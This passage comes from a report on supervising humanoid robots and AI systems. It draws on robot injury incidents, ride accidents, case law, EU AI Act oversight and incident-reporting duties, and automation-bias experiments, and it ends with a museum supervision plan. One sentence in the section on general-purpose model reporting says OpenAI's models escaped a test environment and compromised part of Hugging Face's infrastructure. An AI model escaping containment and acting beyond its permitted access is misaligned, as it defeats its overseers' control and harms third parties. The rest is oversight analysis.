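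The Linyi staff noticed and understood the danger but could not stop the machine. If the rental firm is right, the machine was unfit for a place where children might reach it, but the firm has an interest in blaming the machine. Zhou Di, an engineer whom Yicai interviewed, says some operators are not practised with the emergency stop or keep it in an awkward place, and that may have happened here. Either way, people chose to run a routine they could not interrupt, behind a line that a child could climb over.

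On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot at an amusement park in Urumqi, China, struck a boy in the stomach with a roundhouse kick. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* records that the robot, probably a Unitree G1, was performing near children without clear barriers. It adds that the boy's mother said he was not seriously harmed, and that nobody has established why the kick hit him. The parents said that staff were controlling the robot, according to *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026) by RT en Español, a Russian state outlet. TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026) reports that the parents went to the police.

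A subheading in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) attributes to engineers the view that the robot worked "as intended", but the article gives no source. If the robot did work as intended, the failure was the same as at Xiangyang. If it had drifted from its planned position, the machine failed first, and the operator either did not notice or could not stop it. The park failed either way, because a barrier would have protected the boy. According to NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral*, the mother also criticised staff for responding slowly after the kick, which suggests that nobody had the job of watching the audience.

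Most of these accidents happened where there was no barrier, but having one did not always help. Asianet Newsable's *Humanoid Robot’s Dance Demo In China Turns Chaotic* (2026) describes a robot that was spinning and kicking in a cordoned-off area in Shaanxi province on 21 March 2026 when its arm hit a boy in the face. It kept moving while its handlers tried to restrain it. The cordon was evidently too close to the robot, and the handlers probably had no working stop button within reach. In Chengdu that February, a humanoid about 1.6 metres tall left its planned route and knocked down an elderly spectator. The robot seems to have malfunctioned, and again there was no solid barrier between it and the crowd.

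At a technology fair in Shenzhen in 2016, an exhibitor's employee pressed "forward" instead of "back", and the robot drove into a glass panel, which broke and cut a visitor's ankle. *孩子在餐厅跑动，被送餐机器人撞倒受伤，责任算谁的？* (2026), a People's Daily article, reports the manufacturer's explanation of why two safeguards failed. The robot's open face cover had switched off its obstacle sensors without staff realising, and the employee then failed to press stop in time.

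### What the robot trade does about it

A former robot renter told Yicai that some people learn to operate a common model in an hour or two and need no licence. His firm reminded operators about safety but left venue security to whoever had booked the show. If a museum hires such a firm, each may assume the other is watching the crowd.

An amusement park manager, called Huang Nan in 中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), described a more careful approach. His park trains all its staff, uses four regular operators, and has both an operator and a safety officer at every show. It bans large, fast movements while the robot is interacting with children, and staff must clear people away before any big move. This is the right approach because nobody can stop a kick once it begins. Huang also said that the industry has no common standard, that operators do not know how much precaution is enough,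 and that safety depends on self-discipline.

Zhou advises putting a hard barrier around any act with kicks or swinging arms, turning on the limits on the robot's force and range of movement, keeping the stop button close, and training whoever holds it. He warns against relying on the robot to detect people, because a crowd can block its sensors and children run unpredictably. He says many shows leave the force limits off because the act looks better without them.

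### The Smiler

On 2 June 2015, engineers overrode a working safety system on the Smiler, a roller coaster at Alton Towers in Staffordshire. They had sent an empty train round the track as a test, and it failed to complete the circuit. The control system detected that the section ahead was occupied and held back the next train, which had 16 people on board. The engineers did not realise the empty train was still there, so they took the stop for a fault, overrode it and sent the full train into the empty one. Two young women each lost a leg, and three other people were seriously injured.

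HSE blamed the operator, Merlin Attractions Operations, for having no proper system that let engineers work safely on the ride while it was running. It found nothing wrong with the track, the cars or the control system that keeps the trains apart. HSE thought Merlin's arrangements as a whole, from training to fault repair, were too weak to stop a series of staff errors from harming riders. Merlin pleaded guilty to a health and safety offence, and in September 2016 Stafford Crown Court fined it £5 million.

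The machine had detected the danger and stopped. The engineers misunderstood the situation and had the power to act on their mistake. Putting a human in charge of an automatic system can therefore make it less safe, particularly when the system has given false alarms before and a queue is waiting.

The same thing could easily happen with the museum's robot. Suppose it freezes on the ramp while a toddler is sitting behind its legs. The attendant sees nobody in front of it and assumes that a sensor is dirty. Merlin needed a rule that somebody must check the whole track before restarting, and the museum needs a rule that the attendant must walk all the way round the robot first. Stopping should be easy for everyone and restarting should be slow, because a wrong restart can cause someone to lose a leg, whereas an unnecessary stop only means a few minutes' wait.

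### How closely the law expects staff to watch

English courts do not expect anyone to watch children every second. In *Perry v Harris* (2008), parents had hired a bouncy castle and a bungee run for their triplets' tenth birthday. While the mother was helping a child on the bungee run, a 15-year-old somersaulted on the castle and his heel hit a younger boy's head, causing a severe brain injury. According to Davies' *Landmark appeal in bouncy castle brain injury case*, the trial judge held the parents liable for not watching the children continuously and for letting children of different sizes play together.

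The Court of Appeal unanimously reversed this. It decided that a reasonably careful parent could have acted as the mother did, and called the injury a "freak and tragic accident". It also thought the trial judge was wrong to measure her conduct against written safety guidance that the parents had not seen and had no reason to look for.

*Perry* would be of limited help to a museum. An organisation with a hire contract and the maker's instructions can hardly say that it had no reason to look for guidance. The blow on the bouncy castle was also a freak event, whereas news reports from several Chinese cities now describe robots hitting children in the face or stomach. A museum that has looked up accidents involving its type of robot, as HSE tells ride operators to do, can foresee a serious injury. Reasonable care may then require constant watching while the arm is moving within reach of a child,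 though a slow robot behind a solid barrier would need much less.

*CC v Leeds City Council* (2018) concerned a risk the organiser already knew about. A ten-year-old was playing a laser gun game in a dim inflatable structure that the council had set up at Kirkstall Abbey. Soon after going in, he tripped over a raised strip between two sections and fell on his gun, badly injuring his mouth and teeth. Penningtons' *Duty of care in children's activities* explains that the council's risk assessment had identified the danger of tripping and the need to warn players, and that several children had already fallen. Staff gave warnings but did not mention the danger of tripping.

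The council stopped contesting the breach and argued on appeal that a warning would have changed nothing, because the boy could see that the floor was uneven. The High Court rejected this argument because his eyes were still adjusting to the dark, and a child who knows a step is there does not necessarily understand that it could trip him.

The same reasoning would apply to the museum if its risk assessment recorded that the robot's hand is level with children's heads on the ramp and nobody told the attendant. She needs to know which risks the museum has found, and the children need to hear about them in words they understand, such as "its arm can swing out and hit you, so stay behind the blue line". The museum would find it hard to explain why it left out a warning that costs nothing. But a warning isn't enough for a moving machine, because the children who climbed over the line in Linyi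 had heard several.

### Articles 14 and 26(2) of the AI Act

The AI Act splits supervision of high-risk systems between the developer and the deployer. Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The developer can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

Under Article 14(4), the system must enable the people who oversee it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its capacities and limits well enough to spot anomalies, to interpret its output correctly, and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. To the same extent, it must enable them to disregard or reverse its output, and to halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar.

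That phrase matters for humanoids because a two-legged robot that suddenly loses power falls over, possibly onto the child the attendant was trying to protect. The Unitree G1 weighs about 70 pounds, according to Prada. A safe stop for such a machine means freezing in balance or kneeling.

For remote biometric identification, Article 14(5) also requires the system to be set up so that the deployer takes no action on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. A shop that scans customers' faces for suspected shoplifters would need two trained people to confirm each match before a guard approached anyone.

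Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In an ambulance service that uses AI to rank calls, for example, a dispatcher has competence if she can recognise a call ranked too low, and authority if she can move it up without asking a manager. Support must include enough time, because a dispatcher with twenty calls waiting will accept the software's ranking without checking it.

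Article 26(2) will not bind the museum unless it puts its robot to a listed use, but Article 14(4) is still a good checklist for choosing a robot.

### Must deployers carry out the oversight that developers design?

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find a gap between the developer's duties and the deployer's. A developer must design oversight measures and tell deployers about them, but on their reading deployers "are not required to implement those measures in practice". They argue that the duty to follow the instructions for use does not clearly extend to setting up complex oversight. They regard the monitoring duty in Article 26(5) as passive observation, plus suspending the system when it looks dangerous. That leaves the duty to appoint competent people as the only explicit rule on oversight, which they think is strangely little for the organisations closest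 to what the system does.

If they are right, an ambulance service that buys a call sorter could appoint a well-trained dispatcher to supervise it and never have her check the low-ranked calls, even if the developer specifies that a dispatcher must check each one within two minutes.

The wording of Article 26 makes this reading hard to accept. Paragraph 1 requires "appropriate" measures to follow the instructions for use, and those instructions must cover human oversight, including the measures designed under Article 14. If the instructions include a two-minute check, the service must therefore take appropriate measures to carry it out. Paragraph 2 would also make little sense if the competent person it requires had nothing to carry out.

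The strongest evidence is in paragraph 3, which preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities "for the purpose of ...". This protection would be unnecessary if the deployer could ignore the measures altogether. The natural reading is that the service must ensure the checks happen, but may decide which dispatcher does them and how to arrange the shifts.

The objection still has some force. Paragraph 3 implies a duty to implement the measures but doesn't state one, and a deployer facing a large fine could argue that regulators should not punish it for breaching an implied duty. The word "appropriate" also leaves room for argument about cost. And if the developer's instructions only call for "suitable human oversight", Article 26(1) adds almost nothing to the duty to appoint someone. A short clarification in the Commission's coming guidelines on Article 26 could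 settle most of this.

Gardhouse and colleagues have another criticism, which rewording would not fix. It concerns AI agents, systems that pursue a goal through many steps with little human involvement. They point out that an automatic kill switch needs somebody to specify in advance what should trigger it, and that undoing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to. An agent may also act too fast for a person to follow, and close oversight can cost so much that there is little point in using an agent.

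This applies to the museum's systems to different degrees. The robot has a safe state, standing still with its arms down, and an attendant can see most of what could go wrong. The ticket chatbot is also easy to switch off, but doing so does not retract answers visitors have already read. If the museum let the chatbot issue refunds and rebook school parties by itself, a stop button would be a poor safeguard, because 200 wrong cancellations could go out before anybody looked. A limit of, say, five refunds an hour without human approval would be a better safeguard.

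### How well people catch AI errors

Article 26(2) relies on a competent, trained person to catch mistakes. Experiments published in 2025 and 2026 give reasons to doubt that such a person will, at least when checking an AI system's advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors were given error-free recommendations, and the other half were given recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% and the second 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. These doctors were working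 in their own field and had far more training in AI than most museum attendants will get.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose between job applicants, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI. With no recommendations, or with unbiased ones, people chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, they followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. Some were swayed even though they thought the recommendations were poor. This applies directly to systems such as the call sorter, where a human check is meant to protect people from a biased ranking.

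Paying people to be careful does not solve the problem. Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer, along with an AI assistant secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first of three experiments in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, people scored 25 percentage points higher than those without AI when the assistant was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. In a later experiment, payment for correct answers and immediate feedback improved scores, but a faulty assistant still lowered them.

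Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied the design of the checking job in *Bias in the Loop*, where 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions in a data-labelling task. Some had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error, and this extra work made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Financial incentives had no consistent effect. The best predictor of performance was the reviewer's attitude to AI, with sceptical reviewers catching more errors.

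All four experiments had people do short, artificial tasks on a screen, and none involved a machine that could hit a child. Their results probably have little bearing on an attendant watching a robot arm, because she can see the danger directly and is not taking advice from the robot. They are more relevant to the dispatcher, the college examiner, and whoever reads the chatbot's answers.

They also suggest some easy improvements. The chatbot's reviewer should look up the right answer on the museum's access page before reading the chatbot's answer, so that its confident wording does not influence her. Flagging an answer should take one click, and somebody else should write the correction. The reviewer should not be the enthusiast who persuaded the museum to buy the chatbot. A front-desk volunteer who has never liked it may do the job very well.

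### A supervision plan for the museum

The figures in this plan are worked examples for the robot in the dinosaur hall. The museum should replace them with its own measurements.

Whenever the robot can move, one attendant watches it and has no other duties, such as selling guidebooks or answering visitors' questions. A second person joins her when a school party is in the hall or when somebody is driving the robot by remote control, since the driver does not count as the watcher. The Beijing scheme has two safety officers per robot, but the museum can use fewer people because its robot does not kick. In experiments in the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth found that people watching for rare signals began to miss more of them within half an hour, so two attendants should swap every thirty minutes. If nobody can take over, the robot stops with its arms down until somebody can.

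How far the barrier should stand from the robot depends on how far the robot can get before it stops. Suppose it walks at half a metre per second, the attendant takes two seconds to notice a problem and press the button, and the robot takes another half second to stop. It travels 1.25 metres in that time. Its arm reaches 0.7 metres beyond its body, and a child leaning over the barrier reaches 0.6 metres towards it. The total is 2.55 metres, so the barrier should stand three metres away. ISO 13855, an international standard on machine safety, uses similar arithmetic, multiplying a person's speed of approach by the time the machine takes to stop and adding an allowance for reach.

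The distance protects children only while they stay behind the barrier. A child running at three metres per second would cross the gap in one second, before the attendant could stop the robot. The barrier therefore has to be solid, rather than a rope, and too high for a small child to climb. If the museum wants the robot to lead tours outside the barrier, it should lock the arms against the body, take no more than ten visitors at a time, and have the attendant walk between them and the robot.

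The attendant wears one stop button, and another is fixed to the barrier where any member of staff can reach it. The museum should ask the maker what the robot does when somebody presses the button, and should reject a robot that collapses. Once a week a colleague pushes a foam tube over the barrier without telling the attendant when, and a third person times how long the robot takes to stop. If it takes four and a half seconds instead of two and a half, the museum has to move the barrier back a metre or make the robot walk more slowly.

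Anyone may stop the robot without giving a reason. Only a named supervisor may restart it, after walking all the way round it and writing down why it stopped. If she can't find out why, it stays off for the day.

**Chatbot.** Each day a member of staff reads every answer on the sensitive subjects and a random 100 of the others.

| What staff or visitors find | What the museum does |
|---|---|
| One wrong answer that could injure somebody, such as directions to a steep ramp | Takes the chatbot offline at once |
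| One sexual or cruel reply, or one that encourages something dangerous | Takes the chatbot offline at once |
| Four or more ordinary mistakes in the sample of 100 | Takes the chatbot offline that day and repeats the acceptance test |
| Up to three ordinary mistakes in the sample | Keeps it running and has the mistakes corrected |
| An update that nobody has tested | Takes it offline until staff have repeated the test questions |

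The threshold of four is a compromise between avoiding false alarms and catching problems quickly. If the chatbot's real error rate is 1%, a random sample of 100 will contain four or more mistakes on about one day in fifty, so the museum will rarely switch it off unnecessarily. If an update raises the rate to 5%, the sample will reach the threshold on roughly three days in four. With a threshold of two, the museum would catch the change sooner, but it would also switch off a chatbot with a 1% error rate about one day in four, and staff would soon ignore the rule.

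While the chatbot is offline, visitors to the website should see a plain page with the opening hours, access information and a telephone number. At least two people need to have the password needed to make the switch, and one of them has to be on call whenever the chatbot is running, including at night. If the museum can't arrange that, it should run the chatbot only during opening hours.

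## Information flow: reports to the developer and warnings back

A museum that takes its chatbot offline after a dangerous answer protects only its own visitors. The same chatbot may keep giving that answer at every other venue that rents it until somebody tells the developer and the developer warns those venues.

### One fault in fifty venues

Suppose a guide robot has a fault that makes its arm swing without warning once in every 20,000 encounters with visitors. Fifty venues use the robot, and each has 2,000 encounters a month. A single venue can expect a case every ten months, and about three venues in ten will go a year without one. A museum that sees a case will probably blame a child's sudden movement, because it has no other cases to compare.

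Together the venues run 100,000 sessions a month, so a developer that hears from all of them can expect five reports a month. It can check whether the five robots ran the same software version or were all standing on a slope. It would notice quickly if an update made the fault five times as common, because it would get about six reports a week instead of about one. A single venue would go from one case every ten months to one every two months, and might need most of a year to be sure anything had changed.

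The developer loses this advantage if venues don't report cases. If they report one in ten, it receives a report every two months on average. If they report one in a hundred, the first report takes 20 months on average, and by then the arm has swung without warning about a hundred times.

### The AI Act's chain of reports

The AI Act sets up a chain of reports for high-risk systems, which will bind an ambulance service that uses AI to rank emergency calls from December 2027. (For AI in certain regulated products, Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists the developer's reporting duties as in force since August 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the August 2028 start for high-risk duties in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.)

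Under Article 26(5), the ambulance service must monitor the call sorter on the basis of its instructions for use and, where relevant, pass information to the developer. For example, dispatchers might notice that the software keeps ranking callers who speak little English too low. If the danger is serious enough that the service must suspend the sorter, it must also tell the developer or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator for products on sale) without undue delay, even if no patient has died.

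If a patient dies because of a low ranking, the service must report a serious incident. It must immediately tell the developer first, then any importer or distributor and the authority. If it can't reach the developer, it takes on the developer's reporting duties, adjusted as necessary.

Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as they control them and unless other law provides otherwise. A deployer that keeps logs for only six months and sees a rare fault once every ten months on average will, more often than not, have deleted the log of the first case before the second happens. Deployers should therefore copy the log of anything odd into a separate file and keep it for as long as data protection law allows.

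The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the developer itself to collect and analyse data on the system's performance "actively and systematically" throughout the system's life. The data "may be provided by deployers" or come from other sources. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the main duties start for developers of call sorters.

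The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the developer to report a serious incident to the authority in the country where it happened, as soon as the developer has established that its system caused the incident or was reasonably likely to have done so. The normal limit is 15 days after the developer becomes aware of the incident, or 10 days if somebody has died. The limit is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states. If necessary, the developer can send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

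The developer must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. A developer that wants to fix the call sorter overnight should tell them before it installs the fix. The authority has seven days from receiving the developer's report to take appropriate measures.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes this process as a chain of notifications. The Act sets the order in which the parties inform one another but does not coordinate what they do, and nobody has to confirm that a dangerous system has stopped running. Warnings travel back along the chain only when a developer takes corrective action, which it must report to its distributors and deployers. If the developer decides that no correction is necessary, other ambulance services may not hear about the incident, and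 they could not look it up because the EU has no public register of incidents.

Suppliers of the most powerful general-purpose models report serious incidents through a separate channel, to the Commission's AI Office. OpenAI told European AI regulators about a July 2026 incident in which its models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) warns that future incidents may not be reportable.

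None of these duties currently binds the museum. Even when machinery law requires the robot's maker to report incidents, the maker can report only those it hears about, so the hire contract should require the museum to tell the maker about incidents.

### What counts as a serious incident

The Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction or event that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The European Commission published a draft that September, announced in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), and accepted comments until November. It does not appear to have published a final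 version.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours for a deployer's report to the developer. If the developer does not answer within 24 hours, the deployer should treat it as unreachable. An ambulance service that emails the developer on a Friday evening about a death should therefore be ready to file the report itself on Saturday evening.

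Harm to health is serious under the draft if, for example, it puts someone in hospital or impairs part of the body, even temporarily. The injury in Xiangyang, where a five-year-old lost four teeth when a robot kicked the child, would probably qualify if the rules covered that robot. The draft also counts indirect harm, such as when software wrongly classes a patient as low risk and a doctor therefore misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to find. A dispatcher who accepted a wrong ranking would be in much the same position.

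The draft covers interference with fundamental rights only if it is significant and on a large scale. One of its examples is a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds. A shop might have to report false alerts from its cameras on this basis if they occurred on the scale alleged against Rite Aid and fell mainly on particular ethnic groups.

The draft also leaves out incidents caused by users using the system in wrong and unexpected ways. This is reasonable when someone deliberately damages a robot, but it also gives the developer an easy reason not to report, since it can nearly always find something the dispatcher or attendant should have done differently. Dreamworld's investigators mostly blamed operators for earlier incidents on the rapids ride, and the hazard remained. A developer that suspects user error should report the incident anyway, say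 what it suspects, and let the authority decide.

### Ride bulletins and hospital reports

Fairgrounds have a well-tested way of getting warnings back to operators. When a ride's manufacturer learns of a new danger, it sends owners a service bulletin that describes the problem and the required remedy. An inspector can then check whether the owner has done the work.

The North Carolina Department of Labor's ride inspection checklist includes bulletins among the things to check. It tells inspectors to check that the Deluxe Sizzler, a spinning ride, complies with four bulletins dated between 1994 and 2006, including one on cracks in the car frames. For the Sky Diver, it cites ten bulletins beside the parts they concern, and one of these entries permits only solid steering wheels. The Round-Up entry cites a bulletin from August 1988. Since the checklist also cites bulletins from 2006, that warning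 was still in use more than 17 years after the manufacturer issued it.

An AI developer could do the same. It might warn owners of the museum's type of robot that version 4.2 can swing the arm too widely on slopes steeper than three degrees. Owners must then lock the arm until they have installed version 4.3, after which they should repeat their trial on the ramp. The museum could follow these instructions without knowing anything about language models, whereas an email announcing "various improvements" would give it nothing to act on.

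Part 803 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires American hospitals to report suspected harm from medical devices. When a hospital learns that a device may have caused or contributed to a patient's death, it has ten working days to tell both the manufacturer and the federal regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It must report a serious injury to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if it does not know who made the device. The manufacturer then normally has 30 days to report to the FDA, or five working days if the danger calls for urgent action.

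Manufacturers must also report malfunctions that would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone if they happened again, even if nobody was hurt the first time. They must investigate each event and try to obtain any information the hospital left out. The FDA publishes reports in a searchable database, so a hospital can look up what has gone wrong with its model of pump elsewhere.

| | Fairground rides | American medical devices | High-risk AI in the EU |
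|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports first | Ride operator | Hospital | Deployer |
| To whom | Maker | Maker, and also the FDA after a death | Developer, then the authority |
| How fast | Promptly | Ten working days | Immediately; 24 hours in the draft guidance |
| Faults that hurt nobody | Those the operator thinks the maker should know about | Maker reports dangerous malfunctions | Only if they suggest that the system presents a risk |
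| How warnings come back | Bulletins, which inspectors may check | Recalls, safety notices and a public database | Notice of corrective action; no public register |

In 1986 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FDA heard of less than 1% of the medical device problems that occurred in hospitals. The more serious a problem was, the less likely the FDA was to hear of it. Hospitals had no legal duty to report problems until Congress created one in 1990.

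In December 2015 the FDA began inspecting 17 hospitals, following reports that some devices had spread infections or cancer inside patients. It found that some hospitals had failed to report deaths or serious injuries despite their duty to do so, and that staff often did not know the rules or had no training in them. Volunteers at a museum's front desk are even less likely to know whom to tell about a problem with an AI system.

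Developers cannot detect every incident by monitoring their own servers. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents happened inside computer systems, where automatic detection should be easiest. A model supplier monitoring its servers would not learn that a robot had hit a child unless somebody reported it.

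### The Fire Ball and hidden corrosion

On 26 July 2017, part of the Fire Ball, a swinging and spinning ride, broke off at the Ohio State Fair with passengers on board. Tyler Jarrell, aged 18, died, and seven others were injured. Inspectors had passed the ride that day. KMG, its Dutch manufacturer, told owners of the same type of ride to stop running it. In August, the company announced that corrosion inside a support beam had thinned the steel over the years until the beam failed.

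KMG said after the accident that 43 of these rides were in use around the world and that none had seriously malfunctioned before. If so, owners had no earlier accident to report. But rust inside a closed beam is invisible from outside, so an inspector has to know to look for it, for instance by measuring the thickness of the steel with ultrasound.

North Carolina's inspection checklist has an entry for KMG's Fireball, the same type of ride. The entry lists the bolts, the shoulder restraints, the emergency stop and one bulletin, about the mounting plates of a cylinder used to set up the ride. It does not mention corrosion, although the checklist does include corrosion in the passenger buckets of another ride, the Ring of Fire. The checklist is undated and comes from another state, so it is not evidence of what Ohio's inspectors knew. But it shows how much inspectors depend on someone else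 to discover a danger and tell them about it.

The accident also shows a limit of relying on reports. Rust in the worst beam could have served as a warning about the other 42 rides, but no owner could report it because nobody had looked for it. KMG was best placed to organise a search, by asking the owners of the oldest rides to have their beams measured. Ohio tightened its inspection rules in 2019 with Tyler's Law, which covers corrosion and metal fatigue.

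### Tessa and an upgrade the charity says it never heard about

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, offered a chatbot called Tessa to help prevent eating disorders. University researchers had designed it around prewritten replies and tested it in a trial with about 700 women. Cass, a company that makes mental health chatbots, ran the chatbot.

In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a campaigner who had had an eating disorder, reported that Tessa had advised her to count calories and eat 500 to 1,000 fewer a day than she burned. This advice is dangerous for many of the people NEDA serves. NEDA took Tessa offline soon after Maxwell published her account.

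Cass had upgraded Tessa in 2022 with a feature that used generative AI to answer questions, so the chatbot could give answers that no researcher had written. Cass's chief executive told NPR, the American public broadcaster, that the upgrade was part of the company's contract with NEDA. NEDA said that nobody had told it about the change and that it would not have approved it.

Both accounts could be true, since a contract can allow a vendor to improve its product without requiring it to announce each improvement. By NEDA's account, it knew only about a chatbot with fixed replies that was supported by a published trial, but its users were talking to a changed version. Cass knew what it had changed but was less able than NEDA to judge how a calorie target could affect someone with anorexia. If Cass had sent a one-paragraph notice, NEDA could have assessed that risk. NEDA could also have found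 the problem by asking Tessa about weight loss every week. Instead, it acted after a member of the public reported the problem on social media.

### What stops reports

If a museum writes to a robot's maker that the robot hit a child, the child's lawyer may later produce the letter in court. American law limits this risk for hospitals that report problems with medical devices. A private litigant generally cannot use a hospital's report as evidence unless the person who made the report knew it was false, and under 21 CFR Part 803 a report is not an admission that the device caused the harm. Articles 26 and 73 of the EU AI Act contain no such protection.

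The EU could add one, provided that it covered only the report and the child's family could still use the robot's logs and the witnesses. Until then, the museum should report what happened without giving an opinion about whose fault it was. Its insurer will probably insist on leaving that out anyway. Keeping quiet is legally risky too, since in *Furmedge* Brouhaha had to pay a larger share because it had not told the council about its staff's experience in Liverpool.

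**Confidentiality.** Business contracts often treat what a customer learns about a product as the supplier's secret. Such a clause would not normally stop the museum from telling the developer about a fault, but it could prevent it from warning another museum. Some software licences also forbid customers to publish test results, as Oracle's database licence did. The museum should ask for a clause that lets it share safety problems with regulators, insurers and other users of the same product.

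Model suppliers' usage policies can also discourage reports. OpenAI bans unsolicited safety testing, so a museum employee who found a fault by trying to provoke the chatbot may worry that the museum will lose access if they report it. Developers could remove this worry by promising not to punish customers who report faults in good faith.

It also helps if customers know where to send a report. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety frameworks of eleven AI developers and found an explicit reporting channel in six. Some of the other five may well have a channel that their frameworks do not mention, but a museum should still find out where to send reports before it needs to send one.

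Some model suppliers let business customers choose "zero data retention", under which the supplier does not store their conversations. This protects users' privacy, but the supplier also cannot look up an exchange that went wrong, such as one in which its model sent a wheelchair user to a goods ramp. Sidhu and colleagues treat the balance between privacy and monitoring as an open problem, partly because researchers have shown that attackers can sometimes recover personal details from anonymised data.

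The museum can manage this conflict more easily. It can leave the setting on, keep its own short-term record of conversations, and send the developer only the few exchanges that went wrong, with names removed. It must check that the chatbot company lets it export those records, or there may be no copy.

Information can be lost when integrators sit between the deployer and the model supplier. When the museum's robot misbehaves, the museum tells the rental firm, which should tell the robot maker, which should tell the model supplier. If each of the three passes on 80% of the cases it knows about, the model supplier learns of about half. It also learns less about each one. "The arm hit a child at the top of the ramp while the robot was describing a tyrannosaur" may reach the supplier as "customer unhappy with gestures".

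Fifty venues might also hire from ten rental firms. Each firm would then see only one case every two months, which is too infrequent to reveal a pattern quickly. The museum should therefore send its report to the rental firm and the robot maker at the same time. The museum may have no contact at the model supplier, so the robot maker should have to forward anything about the robot's speech or choice of gestures.

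A report is much less useful if nobody knows which version of the software was running. If a museum reports that a robot's arm swung too widely on Tuesday, the developer may test Thursday's version and find nothing wrong. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the Commission's draft reporting template asks for software and firmware versions. A deployer can supply these only if the system displays them, so the robot should show its version number on its status screen and record it in its logs for every session. Each supplier in the chain should also have to announce its changes, because the robot maker's version number may stay the same when the model supplier updates the model.

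### Should a deployer's evidence trigger an official evaluation?

Perez argues that banks, hospitals and airlines often encounter an AI failure before the model's developer does, but depend on that developer more completely than earlier deployers depended on manufacturers. An airline has its own engineers and flight data for aircraft it did not build, and an independent investigator can examine an accident, but AI deployers cannot inspect the models they use. When they discover a failure, they are obliged to suspend their own use and notify others, but they have no say in whether the system keeps running elsewhere.

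Perez proposes three changes to EU law. Deployers would get access to the developer's records of its tests on the system. They would report serious incidents to the developer and the authority at the same time. And if a deployer produced credible evidence that a system might need to be stopped, the authority would have to evaluate the system under Article 79 and give a reasoned decision within a fixed period.

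The first change would help most before anything goes wrong, because the ambulance service could see whether the developer had ever tested the call sorter on callers with little English. The second would save little time, since the draft guidance already gives deployers only 24 hours. It would mainly let the authority hear the deployer's account before the developer could shape it. This has a precedent in Part 803, which already requires hospitals to report a death to both the manufacturer and the FDA.

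The third change would fill a gap in Article 73. The authority's seven-day limit starts when the developer reports a serious incident. It does not apply when an ambulance service warns the authority about a pattern of low rankings that has not yet killed anybody. The service has to suspend its own sorter, but the authority can leave the warning unanswered while twenty other services keep using theirs.

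The obvious objection is that authorities would receive more complaints than they could evaluate. They are only beginning to build the skills to test AI systems, and a fixed deadline might rush them into declaring a system safe. A deployer that is disputing its bill or wants to leave its contract would also have a reason to exaggerate. Much depends on how "credible" is defined, and a sensible threshold would be either one serious injury with logs to support the report, or the same fault at two or more unconnected deployers. In the fifty-venue example, full reporting would normally meet the second condition within the first month.

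With a threshold like that, the proposal seems worth adopting. It still would not help the museum, because it builds on duties that cover only high-risk systems. Product safety regulators can act on a complaint about a dangerous robot, but the museum could not insist on a reasoned answer.

### Near misses and the form of a report

Sidhu and colleagues find that existing rules and databases define "incident" differently. The AI Incident Database includes events that nearly caused harm, while the EU's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm. No widely used system collects near misses in AI, although other high-risk fields do this routinely.

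Near misses would give the museum much more information than accidents. Suppose the robot's arm narrowly misses a visitor ten times for every time it hits one. If the fault causes one hit per venue every ten months, each venue can expect one near miss a month, and the developer could hear of fifty a month. A single museum might then notice the problem before anybody got hurt.

Near misses should go to the developer in a sentence or two, and to the authority only when the developer sees a pattern or fails to respond. Reports take time to write and to read, which is the argument against requiring them. Staff who have to fill in a long form every time a child steps back from the robot will soon stop doing it, and an authority that received every form would struggle to find the serious ones.

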